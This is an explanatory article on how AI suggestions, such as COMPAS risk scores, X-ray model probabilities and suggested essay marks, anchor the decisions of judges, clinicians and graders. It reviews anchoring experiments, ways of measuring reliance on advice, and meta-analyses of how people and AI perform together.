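# How AI Suggestions Anchor the Decisions of Judges, Clinicians and Graders

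## Anchoring, automation bias and the AI suggestions that professionals see

Anchoring is the shift of a person's judgment toward a value they have just seen, whether or not that value is informative. Psychologists have studied it for half a century with random numbers, asking prices and prosecutors' demands. The subject now matters in practice in courts, hospitals and schools, where some decisions begin with an AI suggestion. An AI suggestion is a number, label, verdict or written answer that an algorithm or model gives to the person who makes the final decision.

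A judge in an American state court who is about to sentence a defendant may find a COMPAS score in the file. COMPAS is a program that gives defendants a score of up to ten to predict whether they will commit another crime within two years. The judge can disregard the score and is responsible for the sentence. A radiologist opens a chest X-ray and sees an image-reading model's estimate of an 82% probability of pneumonia beside it, but the radiologist signs the report. A teacher opens an essay in a marking program that already shows 14 out of 20, but the teacher decides the final mark.

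Each of these people is a human in the loop, someone who must review or make a decision that an AI system informs. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for this arrangement in medicine. Errors injure patients, and the law has not settled who is liable when a machine makes one, so the clinician keeps responsibility for the diagnosis. This protects the patient only to the extent that the radiologist would notice if the 82% were wrong. If seeing the 82% has changed the radiologist's conclusion, that conclusion is not a fully independent check on the AI.

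### The wheel of fortune

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked participants whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Participants then estimated the percentage. Those who had seen 65 estimated 45% on average, and those who had seen 10 estimated 25%, according to *Anchoring effect*, a review by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack.

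Using a wheel rules out the possibility that people are reasonably treating the number as a hint. As the behavioural economics writer Collins (2025) points out in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, a listener who is asked whether Elvis was older or younger than 75 when he died may reasonably think the questioner picked 75 for a reason. Nobody can think that about a number from a wheel, so any effect it has on the answer is a mistake.

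Anchoring is hard to get rid of. Mussweiler and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave higher estimates of Gandhi's age after considering the absurd figure of 140, and in which the influence of a number was still measurable a week later. Neither offering a prize for the best estimate nor warning people about the distortion and its direction helped.

Some older anchoring findings have held up better than others. In one experiment, people who had copied out five pages of numbers around 4,500 gave higher estimates of how many students at their university would get cancer. A later meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, pools 2,601 results and reports reduced or null effects for numbers encountered incidentally, as in that experiment. The average effect across the literature is still large, at 0.825 standard deviations, and remains large after correction for publication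 bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results). An AI suggestion differs from an incidental number because it proposes an answer to the question the professional has to answer.

### Estate agents, judges and loaded dice

Expertise is weak protection against anchoring. In 1987, Northcraft and Neale gave estate agents a ten-page booklet with everything they needed to price a house, including its listing price. The researchers varied only the listing price, setting it above or below the appraised value, for instance at $83,900 or $65,900. Agents who saw a higher listing price gave higher valuations. A later study of the same question, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, reports an anchoring index of 67% for professional agents, meaning that the gap between the two groups' average answers was about two thirds of the gap between the two anchors.

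A listing price gives an agent some information, because somebody looked at the house and thought it might sell for that much. A prosecutor's demand is also informative, because it comes from a lawyer who knows the case. Experiments on sentencing gradually removed this justification for being influenced by an anchor.

In 2001 Englich and Mussweiler gave German trial judges, who had more than 15 years of experience on average, the file of a rape case and a demand of either 34 or 12 months. The demand came from a computer science student in the role of prosecutor. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer, by Mussweiler and colleagues' account. (The averages that Berthet (2022), in *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making*, reprints for the 2001 paper are 24.4 and 17.6 months, which is a gap of slightly under seven.)

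A student's sentencing demand might still have had some merit, so Englich, Mussweiler and Strack used demands that openly came from chance in the experiments of *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). As Englich describes in *Blind or Biased?* (2006), participants read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant passages of the penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of three or nine months on probation, said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and passed sentence.

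In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read a prosecutor's sentencing demand and were told that the number had been randomly generated. In another, junior lawyers threw a pair of dice and wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give a total of three or nine. In both experiments, the higher number led to higher sentences. Yet 79% of the dice throwers had described the demand as irrelevant to their decision.

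Retellings often wrongly say that experienced judges threw the dice, and some quote average sentences of five and eight months beside an anchoring index of 67%. Those averages would give an index of 50%, since they differ by three months and the anchors by six. It is safer to use the standardised figures in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, where Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues calculate a difference of 0.80 standard deviations among the 52 dice throwers and 0.71 among the 39 judges and prosecutors. These effects are large but come from small samples, which is the usual reason to look for more studies.

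There are more. Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of numeric legal decisions, with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 had legal training. They kept two kinds of study apart:

| Comparison | Average effect (standard deviations) | After correction for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor against no anchor | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| High anchor against low anchor | 0.91 | 0.62 |

The correction removes about a third of the published effect, but the rest is still sizeable. Anchors moved legal professionals a little less than lay people in both kinds of study (0.49 against 0.64 in the first, 0.84 against 0.94 in the second), but neither difference was statistically significant. If expertise reduces anchoring, it does so only slightly. In experiments by Englich's group, experienced judges' sentences were just as biased as those of junior lawyers, but the judges felt much more certain of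 them.

She also found that defence lawyers, whose job was to counter the prosecutor's demand, moved their own recommendations toward it, apparently without noticing.

Most of this research uses written descriptions of hypothetical cases. These experiments isolate the effect of the anchor, but they leave doubt about whether it holds in real courtrooms. Judges tend to dismiss the findings for this reason, and Berthet counts it as one of two main gaps in the literature. The other is that group averages do not show which judges the anchor influenced, or by how much. Studies of actual court files show that judges give heavy weight to prosecutors' requests, but they do not isolate anchoring as the cause, because a prosecutor and a judge who read the same evidence ought to agree fairly often even without it.

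### Why a suggestion moves a decision

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from a value, move away from it in the right direction and stop too soon, perhaps at the first answer that seems acceptable. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, knowing that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature, and work down until a figure sounds right. This explanation works well for starting values that are plainly wrong but badly for plausible ones, as Mussweiler and colleagues argue, because a person who finds the value acceptable has no reason to adjust it. Many AI suggestions are plausible, and a teacher who sees a suggested mark of 14 beside a competent essay does not start by rejecting it.

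Mussweiler and Strack instead propose selective recall, which they call "selective accessibility". To compare a case with a value, people first consider whether the value might be correct, which brings to mind information that supports it. That information is still fresh when they make their own estimate. The three experiments in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* support this account, and one of them shows that the value influences the estimate more when the recalled information applies to the second question. For example, considering a figure for the height of the Brandenburg Gate influences estimates of its height more than estimates of its width.

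*Playing dice with criminal sentences* found a similar pattern in law. In its fourth study, participants who had faced a high sentencing demand thought of incriminating arguments more readily than those who had faced a low one. On this account, a radiologist who sees an 82% estimate for pneumonia beside an X-ray looks for signs of the disease, and will usually find some if the image is hazy.

Frederick and Mochon dispute that anchors change what people believe. They argue that an anchor changes only how people use the response scale, so a judge who has seen a high number gives a longer sentence without thinking any worse of the defendant. The sentence is longer under either theory, and Bystranowski and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours neither and that each may explain part of the effect.

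Effort also matters, because accepting a suggestion takes almost no work compared with checking it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman called such shortcuts "highly economical and usually effective", but added that they lead to predictable errors. Collins cites an argument by Griffiths and colleagues that starting from an anchor and adjusting can be the best strategy available once the effort of thinking is taken into account. A clinician with a long worklist has an obvious reason to use this strategy.

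Rosbach and colleagues list cognitive load and the difficulty of verifying an output among the suspected causes of over-reliance, though some earlier studies found that people under time pressure relied more on automation and others found that they relied on it less. Saving effort cannot fully explain anchoring, because offering a prize for accuracy did not improve people's answers, as it should have if they anchored only to save effort.

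The remaining explanation is deference. In ordinary conversation, people assume that a speaker who mentions a figure has chosen a sensible one. Mussweiler and colleagues accept that this assumption probably explains part of the effect when the anchor is relevant, as a listing price is. People have more reason to make the assumption about an AI suggestion than about a stranger's question, because a court or hospital has chosen to install the system. Users also tend to go along with automation when they trust it more than their own judgment, according to work by Lee and Moray that Rosbach and colleagues cite.

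Fear of blame may also push judges to follow a risk score. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high score and the defendant commits a new offence, the file will show that the judge overruled a warning, whereas a judge who followed the score can cite it as a justification. This motive is plausible, but the anchoring experiments cannot test it because their participants sentenced fictitious defendants and had nothing to fear from being wrong.

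### Anchoring is not the same as automation bias

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than its accuracy warrants, including accepting wrong outputs without checking them. Researchers first observed it in aviation. It can cause commission errors, in which a person adopts a wrong output, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Rosbach and colleagues take this distinction from earlier work.

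Anchoring and automation bias overlap, and authors use the terms loosely. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on machine advice as a facet of automation bias, but it helps to distinguish the two. Suppose that a teacher would have given an essay 11, but settles on 13 after seeing a program's suggested mark of 14. This is anchoring, whatever mark the essay deserves. If it deserves 14, the teacher's mark has become more accurate, and there is no automation bias. If it deserves 11, and the program often overrates essays of this type, the teacher has given the program too much weight, which is also automation bias.

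Anchoring and automation bias can also occur separately. A radiologist who overlooks a fracture because the software highlighted nothing has made an omission error without any number to anchor on. Conversely, the junior lawyers in the dice study anchored with no machine involved, on a source that most of them had just called irrelevant.

The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Telling the teacher how often the marking program errs might correct misplaced trust, but it may do much less to reduce anchoring, because people's answers in the older experiments still moved toward the number after an explicit warning.

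### What an AI suggestion has that a dice roll lacks

Unlike a dice roll, a COMPAS score contains information about the defendant, whatever its faults. Similarly, a model that reads X-rays better than chance gives the radiologist evidence, and ignoring it altogether would also be an error.

Collins objects to the phrase "anchoring bias" because starting from an anchor can be sensible. Someone valuing a four-bedroom house does well to start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door. Collins criticizes a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, who told participants that a model was 85% accurate at predicting whether students would pass a class and let them see that accuracy in training. The researchers then deliberately flipped some of the model's predictions, which cut its accuracy on the test to 58%. Participants followed many of the wrong predictions. Collins argues that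 they were making sensible use of what the experimenters had told them, and that the experimenters had misled them.

Collins adds that when an algorithm outperforms people, as it does in most statistical tasks of this sort, the more common mistake is to give its output less weight than its accuracy warrants, which is called automation neglect.

Collins is right that moving toward an AI suggestion is not in itself a mistake. But the dice results count against the idea that people who move are simply weighing evidence. If they were, worthless anchors should have had almost no effect in the legal studies. Bystranowski and colleagues sorted the anchors by relevance and found average effects, compared with a control group, of 0.52 standard deviations for irrelevant anchors, 0.57 for potentially relevant ones and 0.59 for relevant ones. The first and last averages are based on only a dozen results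 each, so their similarity is a rough finding, but it suggests that people do not very closely match the weight they give a number to its value as evidence.

An AI suggestion probably influences people both through the information it contains and through the mere fact that they have seen it. The final decision does not show how much each contributed. The teacher who settles on 13 after seeing the program's 14 may have learned something from that score, or may only have been anchored by it.

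## How the pull of a suggestion is measured, and when it is an error

Researchers measure how much a suggestion contributed to a final decision either by showing different suggestions to different people and comparing their answers, or by asking each person for an estimate before and after the suggestion. Both methods measure how far people move, but whether they should have moved that far depends on how accurate the people and the AI are, and on how much of the evidence they used is the same.

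### Comparing groups: the anchoring index

The anchoring index compares two groups who judge the same thing after seeing different numbers:

anchoring index = (high-group mean − low-group mean) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the average answers were as far apart as the anchors. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the anchors were 65 and 10 and the groups' average estimates were 45 and 25, so the index is 20/55, or 0.36. For the German judges who considered a demand of 34 or 12 months, Berthet reprints averages of 24.4 and 17.6, so the index is (24.4 − 17.6)/(34 − 12), or 0.31.

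In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman asked a separate group to answer the questions without any anchor, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers. This keeps the anchors within the range of answers that people give. An absurdly high anchor would increase the denominator of the index, so the index could look small even if the anchor had moved people's answers a long way.

The same method works for AI suggestions. Suppose half of a group of graders see a suggested mark of 8 for an essay and the other half see 5, and their average marks are 7.2 and 6.0. The index is 1.2/3, or 0.4. The suggestions were assigned at random, so the quality of the essay cannot explain the gap. But the index describes the group and cannot identify which graders changed their marks because of the suggestion.

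### Comparing before and after: the weight of advice

The weight of advice does describe individuals, provided that they give an estimate before they see the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A grader would give an essay 7.5 but sees a suggested 5 and settles on 6. The grader has moved 1.5 of the 2.5 points between the original score and the suggestion, so the weight is (6 − 7.5)/(5 − 7.5), or 0.6. If all graders moved by the same share, the anchoring index would equal that share, because each group's average would shift by that fraction of the distance to its anchor.

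The formula is undefined when the suggestion matches the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. When the two are very close, a small change can produce a large weight. For example, a grader who starts at 7.5, sees a suggested 7.4 and ends at 7.0 has a weight of 5. The weight is negative when the grader moves away from the suggestion, so one who starts at 7.5, sees a suggested 5 and raises the mark to 9 has a weight of −0.6.

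Many researchers clip such values to the range from 0 to 1. This treats the grader who moved away from the advice as if they had ignored it. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) point out in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that clipping biases the average toward finding that people take advice. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays between 0 and 1, which divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the remaining distance to the advice. This version also gives 0.6 for the first grader, but it gives 0.27 for the grader who went up to 9, so a move away from the advice looks like mild acceptance of it.

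Averages can also mislead. A mean weight of 0.5 might come from graders who all moved halfway to the program's suggestion, or from a group in which half ignored it and half copied it. People in these experiments often choose one estimate outright, and the difference matters greatly for safety because those who copy the program would pass on every error it made.

### How much weight people usually give advice

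Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 17,296 participants and found an average weight on advice of 0.39. The description of the advisor made the clearest difference. The weight was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Correcting for studies that may be missing from the literature lowers these figures to 0.29, 0.36 and 0.41. When the description was neutral, the weight was 0.55 on subjective or uncertain questions and 0.35 on questions with a definite answer.

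People seem to give advice from algorithms at least as much weight as advice from humans. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.45 in earlier experiments with algorithmic advice, and an average of about 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an algorithm's help.

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi and colleagues, 2022) reviews possible reasons why people generally take too little advice. One is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the advisor's. Another is that they anchor on their own first estimate and stay too close to it. Anchoring can therefore reduce the influence of an AI suggestion as well as increase it, depending on which number the person had in mind first.

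These averages measure how far people typically move toward advice, which is a poor guide to how far they should move. Rosbach and colleagues note that their pathologists moved further toward an AI than the 30% typical for human advice, but this would be an error only if 30% were the correct amount. Bailey and colleagues use 50% as their standard of rational advice-taking, which is correct only if the person's own estimate and the advice are equally accurate.

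### How much weight an ideal user would give it

Suppose that a grader and a marking program both make errors that average out to zero, and that the errors are independent of each other. Call the standard deviation of the grader's errors s_h and that of the program's errors s_a. If the grader gives the program a weight of w, the error in the final mark has a variance of (1 − w)² × s_h² + w² × s_a². This is smallest when

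w = s_h² / (s_h² + s_a²)

If the grader's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and the program's have a standard deviation of 8, the ideal weight on the program's suggestion is 100/164, or 0.61. A grader with a measured weight of 0.44 would be showing automation neglect, even though the program had plainly influenced the marks. The ideal weight would be 0.8 if the program's standard deviation were 5, and 0.2 if it were 20. With an ideal weight of 0.2, the same measured weight of 0.44 would be automation bias.

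Missing the ideal weight by this much adds little error. With errors of 10 and 8 points, the best mix has an error of 6.2 points, and a weight of 0.44 gives 6.6. In this example, any weight between 0.22 and 1 beats both the grader alone and the program alone, so unequal weights can be some way from ideal and still be worth using. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, note that earlier research had usually found averaging more accurate than picking the better estimate, but had left out the unequal weights that people often use.

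The assumption that errors average out to zero matters more. If the program marks everything five points too high and the grader does not know it, a weight of 0.61 makes the final marks three points too high on average.

### When the errors are not independent

A radiologist and an image-reading model look at the same X-ray, and a blurred image can mislead both. If r is the correlation between their errors, the ideal weight becomes

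w = (s_h² − r × s_h × s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2 × r × s_h × s_a)

The table keeps the standard deviations at 10 for the person and 8 for the AI, and changes only the correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Ideal weight on the AI | Error at the ideal weight | Error at a weight of 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 8.7 |

When the person's and the AI's errors are correlated, the ideal weight shifts toward whichever is more accurate, and combining their opinions helps less. At a correlation of 0.8, the person's opinion adds no accuracy, and a compromise that would have helped if the errors were independent does worse than the AI alone.

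Correlated errors also make two opinions agree more often, and people easily take that agreement as reassurance. According to Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?*, sources whose errors depend on each other agree more often but are usually less accurate. By contrast, in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, summarized in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that combined people and AI models did best because the two made systematically different errors, which cancelled out.

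### Yes-or-no questions: the log-odds model

A patient either has pneumonia or does not, so a diagnosis cannot move partway toward a suggestion, but the probability the clinician assigns to pneumonia can. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measures this movement with a model adapted from earlier work by Grether.

The model uses odds instead of probabilities. A 30% probability of pneumonia means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The strength of the AI's evidence is its likelihood ratio, or how many times more often the AI gives this output for patients with pneumonia than for patients without it. If the ratio is 4 and the evidence is entirely new to the radiologist, the odds should rise fourfold, to 1.71, which is a probability of 63%.

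Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each part can then have a weight:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

Here b is the weight on the AI and d is the weight on one's own view. In the example, the logs are 1.39 for the AI and −0.85 for the radiologist, which add up to 0.54, the log of 1.71. An ideal user has b and d both equal to 1. With d still at 1, a b of 1.5 would move the radiologist's estimate to 77%, and a b of 0.5 would move it only to 46%.

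Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as b greater than d, and automation neglect as b less than d. A radiologist with both weights at 0.5 therefore shows neither, but ends up at 57% instead of 63% because they give all evidence too little weight.

Now suppose that half of the AI's log evidence comes from a shadow on the X-ray that the radiologist had already considered in reaching 30%. The other half is new and has a likelihood ratio of 2, since 2 × 2 = 4, so the right answer is 46%. A radiologist who overlooks the overlap but has a b of 0.5 also reaches 46%, by accident. If the next case has the same numbers but the AI's evidence is all new, the same b will leave the radiologist at 46% when the right answer is 63%.

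Agarwal and colleagues call the failure to allow for shared evidence "signal dependence neglect". In their experiment with CheXpert, a model that reads chest X-rays, the equation fitted radiologists best when it included this failure, with a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88. Those weights would take the radiologist in the example from 30% to 40%.

A clinician who gives proper weight to their own view but too little to the AI's moves in the right direction and stops short. If they cross the threshold for treating the patient, a full update would have crossed it too, so seeing the AI's output cannot make their decision worse than it would have been without it. However, a clinician who gives the AI too much weight can cross a threshold that they should not have crossed.

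A radiologist who neglects shared evidence can even move their estimate in the wrong direction. If the shadow alone favours pneumonia by a ratio of 5, and everything else the AI has detected counts slightly against it, with a ratio of 0.8, the AI's overall ratio is still 4. The radiologist has already counted the shadow, so the AI's output should lower their estimate from 30% to 26%. If they treat the 4 as new evidence, their estimate rises instead, reaching 38% even with a b as low as 0.26.

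### Why regression weights can mislead

Researchers often estimate reliance by running a regression across many cases to predict people's final answers from their first answers and the AI's suggestions. In the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues, this gave a weight of 0.55 to the pathologists' own estimates and 0.44 to the AI's. They interpreted the AI's positive weight as confirming anchoring bias, though an ideal user would also give the AI a positive weight. They also warn that such weights are hard to interpret when the person and the AI have the same information. Their estimates then rise and fall together, which makes their contributions harder to separate.

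Another problem is that an AI's suggestions can help to predict a pathologist's estimates even when the pathologist ignores them. Suppose a pathologist estimates the percentage of tumour cells on a set of slides, then does so again two weeks later without looking at any suggestion. Both sets of estimates follow the true percentages with some error, as do the AI's. The AI's figures contain information about the slides that the first set missed, so they help to predict the second set.

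Suppose the true percentages have a standard deviation of 20, the pathologist's errors 10 and the AI's errors 8. Suppose also that half of the variance in the pathologist's errors carries over to the second set and the rest is new, and that the AI's errors are independent of the pathologist's. The regression then gives the AI a weight of 0.28, even though the AI had no influence. If none of the pathologist's errors carried over, the weight would be 0.56.

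A comparison group that made both estimates without the AI would show how much of a measured weight arises in this way. The pathology study had no such group, so its figure of 0.44 may overstate the AI's influence. The weight of advice has the same problem whenever there is a long gap between the first and final estimates.

Agarwal and colleagues used each radiologist's reported probabilities without the AI to stand in for what that radiologist had seen in the X-ray, and corrected for noise in those reports using other radiologists' readings of the same cases. This works only if the reports capture everything relevant that the radiologist and the AI both saw. The estimates also depend on how the statistical model treats overlapping evidence. Across the three versions they compared, b ranged from 0.25 to 0.53 but was always below d.

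### Is following good advice a bias?

Collins argues that following informative advice is not in itself a mistake, and that to call it a bias, researchers need a model of what a sensible person would have done with the same information. Even a perfect measure of the advice's influence would not replace that model.

Suppose a worker gets 60% of cases right alone and learns that an AI gets 85% right. If the worker can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, the best strategy is to follow it every time and be wrong in 15 cases out of 100. A common definition of appropriate reliance, which requires people to accept the AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones, would count those 15 cases as over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) criticizes this definition for mixing up people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy with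 how they act on those beliefs.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, turn the objection into a formal test. They compare a person's decision with the one a perfectly rational person would have made from the same information. By that standard, someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain has not made a bad decision if the day stays dry. The rational decision is defined only if participants know roughly how likely the outcomes are, how the AI's output relates to them and how the researchers will score the answers. Hullman and colleagues checked 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that reported flaws in human decisions, only 10 had given participants enough information in at least one condition to support the claim.

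Researchers have some replies to this serious criticism of the field. One is to alter suggestions at random, as with the graders who saw 8 or 5. This shows that the suggestion caused the change in marks, which agreement alone would not, because a person and an AI with the same evidence would often agree anyway. It does not show that the change was an error, because a grader who believes that the program is usually accurate has good reason to move toward an altered mark. If people know that the number is random, however, they should give it no weight. The lawyers in the dice experiment threw the dice themselves, and the result still affected the sentences they chose.

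Researchers can also use advice that they know to be wrong, but following it is much harder to defend when participants have reason to distrust it too. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, only the experimenters knew that the flipped predictions were wrong. In other experiments, participants were told that the advice was useless and still moved toward it, even after the researchers allowed for any deliberate use of it.

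For professionals, the equivalent is a seeded error, a wrong AI output that researchers insert to see whether reviewers catch it. A radiologist's training is supposed to make some of these errors detectable. A radiologist who gives up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one has made a harmful switch. But following the AI is still a good policy if it corrects 20 diagnoses for every 5 it spoils, so a study needs to count both corrections and harmful switches.

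The most direct way to judge whether a suggestion's pull is an error is to compare people with the ideal user. Guo and colleagues do this for cases where the person and the AI disagree and the person has to pick one answer. They distinguish the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 54 of 60 clear cases but in only 16 of 40 unclear ones. Always following the AI would give 70 correct answers. An ideal user would follow it in the clear cases and overrule it in the unclear ones, getting 54 + 24 = 78 right. A clinician who follows the AI just as often as the ideal user, but picks the 60 cases at random, would average 54 correct answers, far fewer than the AI alone.

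### Do people move too little?

A forecasting experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues gives some support to Collins's view that people give algorithms too little weight more often than too much. In Collins's reanalysis of the data, participants who chose to use a statistical model and could change ten of its forecasts made the results worse.

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. The results depended heavily on which one was better:

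| Comparison | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |

Two tasks from one set of experiments illustrate the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying bird images, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

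The first result does not show that the hotel-review judges needed a stronger general pull toward the AI, although it seems to support Collins because they would have done better by always following it. Guo and colleagues note that in several studies where people and AI together did worse than the AI alone, most of the loss came from accepting the AI's wrong answers. Collins notes that in the Rastogi experiments, every change that made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions also made them less likely to follow correct ones. Both findings suggest that the main difficulty is telling good suggestions from bad ones, which a general increase or decrease in reliance would not solve.

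People may also have had little chance to learn the difference. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

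Participants working with an AI tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.30 standard deviations when they received both explanations of the AI's output and feedback on the correct answer, though the range of plausible values included zero. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain these results, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments to settle the question.

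They add that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable. In some professions it may never come. For example, a judge who jails a defendant because of a high risk score cannot find out whether that person would have offended if released.

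## Risk scores in sentencing and bail experiments

A risk score predicts recidivism, that is, whether a defendant will offend again within a set period. Most scoring tools work like checklists. An official enters facts such as the defendant's age, charge and previous convictions, and the tool combines them into a number. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, note that most of these tools use older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The company behind COMPAS, one such tool, publishes little about how it works, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it calculates something close to a weighted sum.

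The tools predict reoffending better than chance, but not by much. Researchers often measure them by the probability that a tool ranked a random person who reoffended above a random person who did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. "Reoffended" usually means a new arrest or conviction, so the data miss unreported crimes and reflect decisions about whom to arrest.

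*What's Risk Got to Do With It* (McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues, 2023) explains that in American juvenile courts, a probation officer typically fills in the risk assessment and reports the result to the judge. Adult COMPAS scores can reach a sentencing judge in a similar report. The judge often sees a label such as "low" or "high" rather than a probability. The same file usually contains the criminal record used to calculate the score, so the judge sees evidence that the tool also used.

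### COMPAS scores moved up and down

Vaccaro and Waldo tested the influence of COMPAS scores in two online experiments, which also appear in Vaccaro's thesis, *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making* (2019). The participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They read short profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, listing their race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. They rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. They earned $1, plus $2 if they got more than 65% right.

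One experiment had 225 participants in three equal groups. The first group saw only the profiles, the second also saw the COMPAS scores, and the third saw the scores with a written warning.

| Who made the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the score | 54.2% |
| People with the score | 51.0% |
| People with the score and a warning | 53.5% |
| COMPAS alone | 65.0% |

Neither the score nor the warning made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, which stayed close to 50% even though participants could have reached 65% by copying COMPAS. The score may still have influenced their answers, since they could have changed many of them and made about as many wrong as they corrected. Some participants said they had ignored the scores, while others said they had relied on them heavily, started from them or used them to check their own view.

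The other experiment measured influence directly by showing one group each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by three points and the other group the score raised by three, within limits of 0 and 10. A defendant with a real score of 5 appeared as a 2 to the first group and an 8 to the second. On average, the low-score group rated the same 40 defendants 3.88 and the high-score group rated them 5.96.

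The published anchoring index, averaged across the 40 defendants, is 56.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the two group averages. These differ by 2.08 points, only 35% of the six points that should separate the displayed scores. The limits of the scale explain part of the discrepancy, because a defendant with a real score of 9 appeared as a 6 or a 10, only four points apart. If the real scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, the displayed gap would average 5.1 points and the index would be 41%. For the group averages to produce 56.7%, the displayed gap would have to average 3.7 points, with almost every defendant near one end of the scale. Averaging each defendant's index can give a different result from dividing the averages, but 35% to 41% is the more cautious figure to quote.

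Even that is a large effect. If a clerical error raised a real score by three points, readers' ratings would rise by a little over one point at an index of 35% to 41%. The participants had no reason to distrust the altered scores, but Vaccaro reports that they only sometimes noticed when the scores had affected their decisions.

### Warnings about the score

The warning, one sentence based on language from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis*, stated that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk. Seeing COMPAS scores had made participants' predictions more favourable to white defendants than to Black defendants on some measures of fairness, and Vaccaro found that the warning did not significantly change this. No participant mentioned the warning when asked how they had used the scores. It would have been hard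 to act on because it did not indicate how far to discount a score.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) ran a larger test of the court's warnings with 878 Americans who had jury experience, using fifty past cases. According to Max Planck Law's summary, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Plainer wording and information about the tool's low accuracy made essentially no difference.

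Participants did follow the advice less when the researchers combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers, but the drop came in the cases where the advice was closer to the truth.

### Unequal use of the same score

A score could also influence people more for some defendants than for others. Green and Chen (*Disparate Interactions*, 2019) tested this with 554 Mechanical Turk workers and a risk tool they built to resemble those in American courts. The tool estimated the chance that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. It used age, type of offence and three facts about the defendant's record, but not race. Each participant estimated this risk for 25 defendants, with or without the tool's estimate.

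For each defendant, the researchers calculated the tool's influence as a weight of advice, comparing the average estimates of participants who had and had not seen its figure instead of one person's first and final answers. The average across defendants was 0.61, so participants gave the tool more weight than their own judgment, but still too little. Seeing its estimates reduced the rate of false alarms from 17.7% to 14.8%, but the tool alone had a rate of 10.1%. On a combined measure of accuracy, only 24% of participants who saw the estimates beat the tool. Those who said they had simply followed it did best, so automation neglect better describes participants' average behaviour.

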